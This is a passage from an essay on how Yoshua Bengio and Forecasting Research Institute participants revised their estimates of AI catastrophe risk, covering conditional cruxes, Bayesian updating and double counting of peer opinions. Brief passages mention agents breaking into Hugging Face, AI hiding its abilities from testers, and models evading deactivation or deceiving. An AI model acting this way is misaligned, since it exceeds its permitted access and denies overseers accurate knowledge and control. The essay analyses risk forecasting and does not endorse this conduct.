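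In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions for training. If developers meet those conditions, he says, there is a vanishingly small chance that the system will achieve a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The work would have begun around August 2025, five months before he announced his change of outlook, so his reason passes the timing test.

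His statements from autumn 2025 seem to conflict with this. According to OODA Loop's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal interview, he was as worried as he had been two years earlier. He was probably about two months into the mathematics by then and may not have got far enough to be reassured. But his autumn and January statements are also compatible. In October he said that it would be dangerous to build machines much smarter than us with "their own preservation goals". In January he said that people could build machines without such goals, which doesn't mean that companies will.

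His standard for acceptable risk didn't change either. In the October interview, quoted in Futurism's *Final Destination*, he said even a 1% chance of extinction was unacceptable, and he repeated this to 80,000 Hours in April. He would therefore sound alarmed whether his estimate was 20% or 2%, so the tone of his warnings is a poor guide to that estimate.

Publication dates can also mislead. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reported that Bengio had "renewed his warning", but the quotations came from the October interview, which Fortune had just republished. A reader going by the dates would think he had lost his optimism within weeks of the April conversation.

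Bengio continued to express both views later in 2026. In September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the Hugging Face platform, he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In October, he wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI under human control, but did not expect enough regulation in time. In November, CBS News used his words as the title of *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

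### A safe design has to be used

Fortune wrote in its headline that Bengio had become more optimistic about humanity's future, and in a caption in the same article that his research had changed his outlook on AI safety. His reasons support the caption better, because a safe design lowers the risk only if it works and the people building powerful AI use it.

Suppose the risk of losing control is 20% if nobody uses a safe design and zero if everyone who builds powerful AI does. If they either all use it or all ignore it, then:

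*risk = 20% × (1 − chance the design works × chance people use it if it works)*

The table shows what happens when someone in Bengio's position goes from thinking the design has a 20% chance of working to thinking it has an 80% chance.

| Chance people use it if it works | Risk before | Risk after | Odds of disaster divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 1.3 |
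| 60% | 17.6% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 4.6 |

Raising the probability that the design works from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, which takes very strong evidence. But if there is only a 10% chance that people will use the design, the overall risk hardly changes. So Bengio could be right to have become far more hopeful about his design while keeping almost the same estimate of the overall risk.

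He argues that progress on the design also raises the chance that people use it. In his view, companies take risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. If someone demonstrated a safe design that was just as capable, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it and governments could require it more easily. He even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because it would reason in a more structured way.

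Funding has improved since he made that argument. By April LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and in September Canada and Germany together committed 300 million Canadian dollars (216 million US dollars). Bengio thinks hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the agent version might take "more years than months", whereas Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI systems to outperform human researchers at some company during 2027. LawZero could adapt an existing model to the new training method sooner, but Bengio's mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained that way from the start. He thinks an adapted model would probably still be much safer than current systems, and that a guardrail could give the rest of the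 programme more time.

Some people might also refuse to use a safe design, or misuse it. Bengio pointed out that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell a system to fend for itself. Because he sees a way to prevent loss of control, he now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely. That ranking could change without dictatorship becoming any more likely than before. If loss of control started at 12% and dictatorship at 8%, halving the risk of loss of control would put dictatorship ahead, and the total would fall from 20% to 14%. But an AI that reliably obeys would also be more useful to a dictator, so the risk of dictatorship might rise. LawZero appointed a board partly to stop its work from becoming what Bengio calls "a tool of domination".

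Rob Wiblin recalled that Bengio had given a p(doom) of 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had gone up or down. Bengio declined to answer because there are no scientific data from which to calculate such a number. His reluctance is reasonable, but it means nobody can tell whether his total estimate has moved, or how far.

### His stake in the answer

Bengio founded LawZero, raises money for it and spends most of his time on its central idea. He has also written about how such a stake can distort a researcher's judgement. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that researchers want to see their work as good for the world, which tempts them to take comfort in reassuring arguments. He thought biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

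Bengio was describing his own experience. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI before it was published and understood its argument, but he continued research meant to make AI more intelligent. He told 80,000 Hours that he had known of such arguments for more than a decade, and that the wish to feel good about his work, more than money, had stopped him from taking them seriously.

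Bengio became much more worried in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away, rather than decades to centuries. He also says reason alone would have been too weak, and that love for his children and grandchild made him face the danger. Although emotion contributed to his concern, the shorter timeline was still a strong reason to worry more.

Bengio's later optimism could have come partly from relief. He says that deciding to do something about the risk saved him from his anxiety, which would have lifted his mood whether or not the project succeeded. But relief seems unlikely to be the main cause, because he turned to safety work in 2023 and reports the large rise in optimism only for the period after LawZero began and he worked on the mathematics.

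Bengio still has a stake in what he believes, because the comforting belief is now that his own design will work. He suspects that staff at AI companies are too optimistic about their safety methods for the same reason, and when he told Wiblin that people want to feel good about their work, he added "including me". His alarm also helps his project, because an appeal for money and staff is most persuasive when the danger is urgent and the people appealing have a solution. His October essay asks researchers to leave the leading companies and join efforts like his.

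Bengio's knowledge counts in his favor. He helped invent the methods behind today's AI, and in spring 2026 he understood the mathematics better than outsiders could because he had not yet published it. Someone with no stake would have understood much less. He had also shown in 2023 that he could accept a conclusion that reflected badly on decades of his own work.

Bengio's stake in LawZero matters least for the parts of his optimism that other people can check. By July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for the version that only makes predictions, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026), and mathematicians can look for errors in such an argument whatever his motives. His stake matters more when he judges whether real training will meet the proof's conditions, and most when he judges whether LawZero can finish in time. Founders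 are often wrong about timing, even for a product launch. Goldman reports that Bengio admits few people working on catastrophic risk share his confidence.

Bengio has described two experiments that could show whether his optimism is justified. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would give an existing large model increasing amounts of the new training. Bengio expects this to reduce deception without any loss of ability. If deception doesn't decline, or the models become much less capable, then under the reversal test he should give up some of his optimism.

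A drop in scores on standard tests would not prove that Scientist AI makes models less capable. LawZero has found that most of the freely available models it tested score worse on these tests after a little extra training of any kind, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on the tests. LawZero will therefore need tests that the original developers could not have prepared for.

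## Forecasters whose revisions were recorded in studies

Dalrymple recalled his 2022 estimate four years later, and Smith and Bengio gave no estimates to compare. People who publicly explain a change of mind rarely have a record of what they believed just before each influence. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such records since 2022 by asking groups of people for estimates, letting them argue, and asking again.

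### Two attempts to change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction from AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

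In July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and had too many other questions to discuss at the same time. The institute had already run a smaller study that could test this explanation. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

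Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Robins later relied on the 0.12% figure. These are changes by factors of only 1.3 and 1.2, smaller than rewording a question can produce. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

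Ignorance of the opposing arguments does not explain this well. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's arguments largely matched what the other group wrote. Small changes in belief are also common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done joint research with their critics said it had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

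### Reasons recorded person by person

Rosenberg and colleagues published each participant's first and last estimates, with the reasons that the person gave for any change. Nobody in the concerned group finished with a higher estimate, and six finished with a lower one:

| Before | After | Odds divided by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | 1.5 | More weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive |
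| 60% | 30% | 3.5 | Greater public and political awareness of the risk |
| 25% | 20% | 1.3 | Important people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | 1.4 | Humans' record of driving related species extinct looked less bleak |
| 21% | 18% | 1.2 | Had not previously taken regulation into account |
| 4% | 2.4% | 1.7 | None |

Three of the six gave much the same reason as Bailey, in the same year. Together they account for 57% of the group's total fall in log-odds, and most of that comes from the person who went from 60% to 30%. The public reaction to GPT-4 happened to coincide with the study. Someone who knew only that these people were less worried after two months of arguing with sceptics would probably have attributed the change to the sceptics.

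The person who went from 65% to 55% credited the discussions, but hadn't become less worried about AI taking over. They now assigned about 10% to takeovers that people survive, at least for a time, most of which fall outside the study's definition of catastrophe.

The definition also affected one of the sceptics, who raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they had first overlooked how many disasters the "collapse" clause covered. They then cut it to 0.2% after working out that such a severe collapse meant about 85% of humanity dying. Another sceptic doubled their estimate because most people's were higher, citing "Wisdom of the crowds". But they had already made much larger unexplained cuts, so they still finished at a fifth of their starting figure. Their first and last estimates alone would not show that deference had pushed the number up.

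One sceptic, who began at 1 in 100 million, worked out the rule about expected evidence during a call. They had said there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. It then occurred to them that the forecast must already be too low, so they multiplied it by ten. The rule supports this reasoning, because someone who gives their estimate a 50% chance of rising can expect it to double at most if it does. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic" by their own account. Together the two changes raised the forecast by a factor of 100, the largest revision in the study apart from the correction of a typing error. Neither change was based on a new fact about AI, which suggests that the original estimate wasn't a settled belief.

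### Predicting one's own change of mind

People wrote down all these reasons when they revised their estimates or shortly after, so they relied less on memory than Dalrymple did, but they still knew which way their estimates had moved. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also asked participants to predict what would change their minds. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast, and mostly chose ones that could be answered by 2030.

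For each question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers could then use the rule about expected evidence to calculate how likely that participant should consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance, and would drop to 15% if it happened. Riley's estimate if it didn't happen follows from those numbers:

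*(30% − 0.20 × 15%) ÷ 0.80 = 33.75%*

So Riley's estimate had a 20% chance of falling by 15 percentage points and an 80% chance of rising by 3.75. On average, the answer would move it by 6 points, up or down.

Rosenberg and colleagues preferred a logarithmic measure, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. It starts from a scoring rule that rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If *p* is the present estimate and *q* the new one, the expected improvement in score from moving to *q* is:

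*q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))*

For Riley, this comes to 0.0611 if the researchers halve their estimates and 0.0033 if they don't. Weighting the two by 20% and 80% gives 0.0148. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.611 to Riley on the same scale, so the question about the researchers is worth 2.4% as much. No other question due by 2030 had a higher median value for the concerned group.

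Riley's figures also imply a Bayes factor of 2.4, since going from 30% to 15% divides the odds by that amount. The figures mean Riley must think the researchers have about a 24% chance of becoming this reassured in a safe world and a 10% chance in a world heading for catastrophe. Readers can dispute those two estimates before anyone knows what the researchers will say.

The main advantage of conditional estimates over later explanations is that forecasters record them before they know the result. Judging whether government attention could explain Bailey's fall from 30% to 25% required invented figures for how likely he had thought that attention was and how much he had expected it to improve safety. If he had written down his own figures in January 2023, nobody could suspect him of fitting the reason to the result. He would also have committed himself to a higher estimate if governments had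 done nothing. If his estimate had then fallen by twice as much as he predicted, readers would know to look for a second cause.

### Where the predictions failed

People can be wrong about what will change their minds. The median participant in each group expected that a US law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment would not change their risk estimate. More generally, concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little. Yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of political and public attention, one by half.

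The forecasters may have misjudged in advance how much politics would affect them, or politics may only have been the most presentable explanation for a change with other causes. They may also have found a broad shift in opinion more reassuring than any single law. The study doesn't show which of these is true, but without the earlier predictions nobody would have had reason to doubt the explanation they gave.

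Conditional estimates can also depend on how long people think about them. The researchers asked what participants would believe if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median was 37%, well above their usual estimates. When they spent about an hour on a later version, their median was 17%, below their usual estimates, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. An answer that changes direction with more thought is weak evidence of what a person would do, although someone who expects a disaster to provoke strong regulation might well become less worried after one.

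On other questions too, participants disagreed about whether a given result should raise or lower their estimates. One was whether the evaluators now called METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Most participants who expected to change their minds would become more worried if so. A participant with the alias Ume would instead lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, mainly because Ume thought an AI that powerful would probably reveal its abilities to testers only if it was friendly. This question narrowed the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only by about 5% for a typical pair. Most of that came from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the evaluators did not find these abilities.

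Language models seem to be worse at this kind of prediction. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 events from a public forecasting site, many times each. They compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. They also asked models to name those questions in advance. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random.

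This result doesn't show that people are equally bad at it. It also concerns a different sort of crux, one that varies between repeated forecasts rather than one that would change a forecast if the forecaster learned it. But a human forecaster could use the same method. Someone like Young could write an estimate from scratch every few months without looking at the previous one, then compare the versions to see which assumptions had changed along with the number. Such a comparison might have turned up considerations missing from his list of eleven.

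### Superforecasters in 2026

One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI has since settled well-known conjectures. Going by each group's conditional estimates, this should hardly have changed the sceptics' risk estimates, because their median was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, so the news should have slightly reassured them. Robins, however, listed breakthroughs in mathematics among his reasons for expecting AGI sooner, which raised his risk estimate.

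Later data on superforecasters fit the sceptics' prediction. In the institute's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 (the figure Robins used) and 2.4% by 2100. The tournament's median for 2100 had been 2.13%, so the odds had grown by a factor of only 1.13 in four years of very fast progress. However, the two groups of superforecasters were not identical, and a stable median can hide large individual changes in opposite directions.

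Superforecasters' estimates are low even though they think AGI will probably arrive this century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median chance that AGI would exist before 2100 was about 80%, and their median date, if it did arrive, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If AGI accounts for all of their 2.4% estimate, they think it has about a 3% chance of causing such a catastrophe this century once it exists. They also think AI will probably cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

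Their low figures also depend on what counts as doom. In 2023 the sceptics also estimated the chance of a wider set of outcomes, including AI halving the world's population or making the typical person's life miserable. Their median estimate for at least one of these happening by 2100 was 7.6%, more than 60 times their figure for extinction or permanent collapse. Over the next thousand years it was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

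The 2026 survey also contains conditional estimates that can be used to test experts' later revisions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

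An expert who gave each of those two scenarios a 50% chance would say 6% today. If progress turns out to be rapid and the expert still says 6% in 2030, either good news arrived in the meantime or speed mattered less to the estimate than the expert had thought.

The accuracy of superforecasters and experts so far is little help in deciding which group to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much earlier than either group had expected. Superforecasters had predicted 2035 and experts 2030.

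### When agreement counts as evidence

Each group's best crux due by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said this would make no difference to them. The sceptics' best crux was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, in which case the sceptics' own median would rise to 1%.

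Rosenberg and colleagues considered two explanations for this pattern. People may simply defer to their peers, or they may assume that peers whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only after learning something surprising. The researchers thought the second more likely. Under that explanation, revising an estimate in response to peers would also be rational, provided they had learned something that Riley hadn't already taken into account. If the five researchers halved their estimates because of a published experiment that had already led Riley to lower an estimate, Riley would count the experiment twice by lowering the estimate again in response to them.

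A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that rational people should go further and agree completely. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the theorem as saying that two rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other knows theirs. The article also notes that real people seldom start from the same beliefs, which is the main doubt about applying the theorem. The 2023 groups clearly didn't, and two months of talk didn't remove the difference between many sceptics, who began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group, who began from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

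In laboratory experiments, people usually give advice too little weight. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that people moved about 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway is better when both are equally well informed. The concerned group's median moved only 5% of the way towards the sceptics' median, measured in log-odds, and much of that movement was due to politics. This makes it less plausible that opponents' opinions alone caused large changes like Dalrymple's, but it is weak evidence about the influence of friends and colleagues, whom people trust more.

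When people move their estimates towards each other's, each person can become more accurate without the group's average improving. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two people guess 6 and 18, for an average of 12. After hearing each other's guesses, they change them to 10 and 14. Both are now closer to the truth, but the average is still 12, and an outsider who sees them nearly agree could miss how unsure they were. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found this pattern in a 2011 study in which 144 students in Zurich repeatedly answered factual questions about Swiss geography and crime. Those who saw one another's answers converged and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate.

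To see how much double counting can affect a p(doom), suppose Anna's is 10% and she learns that four colleagues think the risk is tiny. She thinks an independently formed opinion of this kind is 1.5 times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one. Four independent opinions would therefore lower her estimate to 2.1%. If three of the colleagues had adopted the fourth's view, she should lower it only to 6.9%. If the colleagues then lower their own estimates because Anna lowered hers, she should not lower hers again in response.

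Published estimates rarely include enough detail for readers to avoid counting the same forecasts twice, but Robins's 2026 calculation does. A reader who wanted to give him and the superforecasters equal weight might average his 17.42% with their 0.88% and get 9.2%. His figure already gives theirs a weight of 60%, though, so that average would give them 80% of the weight and his own reasoning 20%. Averaging their 0.88% with his inside view of 42.22% weights the two equally and gives 21.6%.
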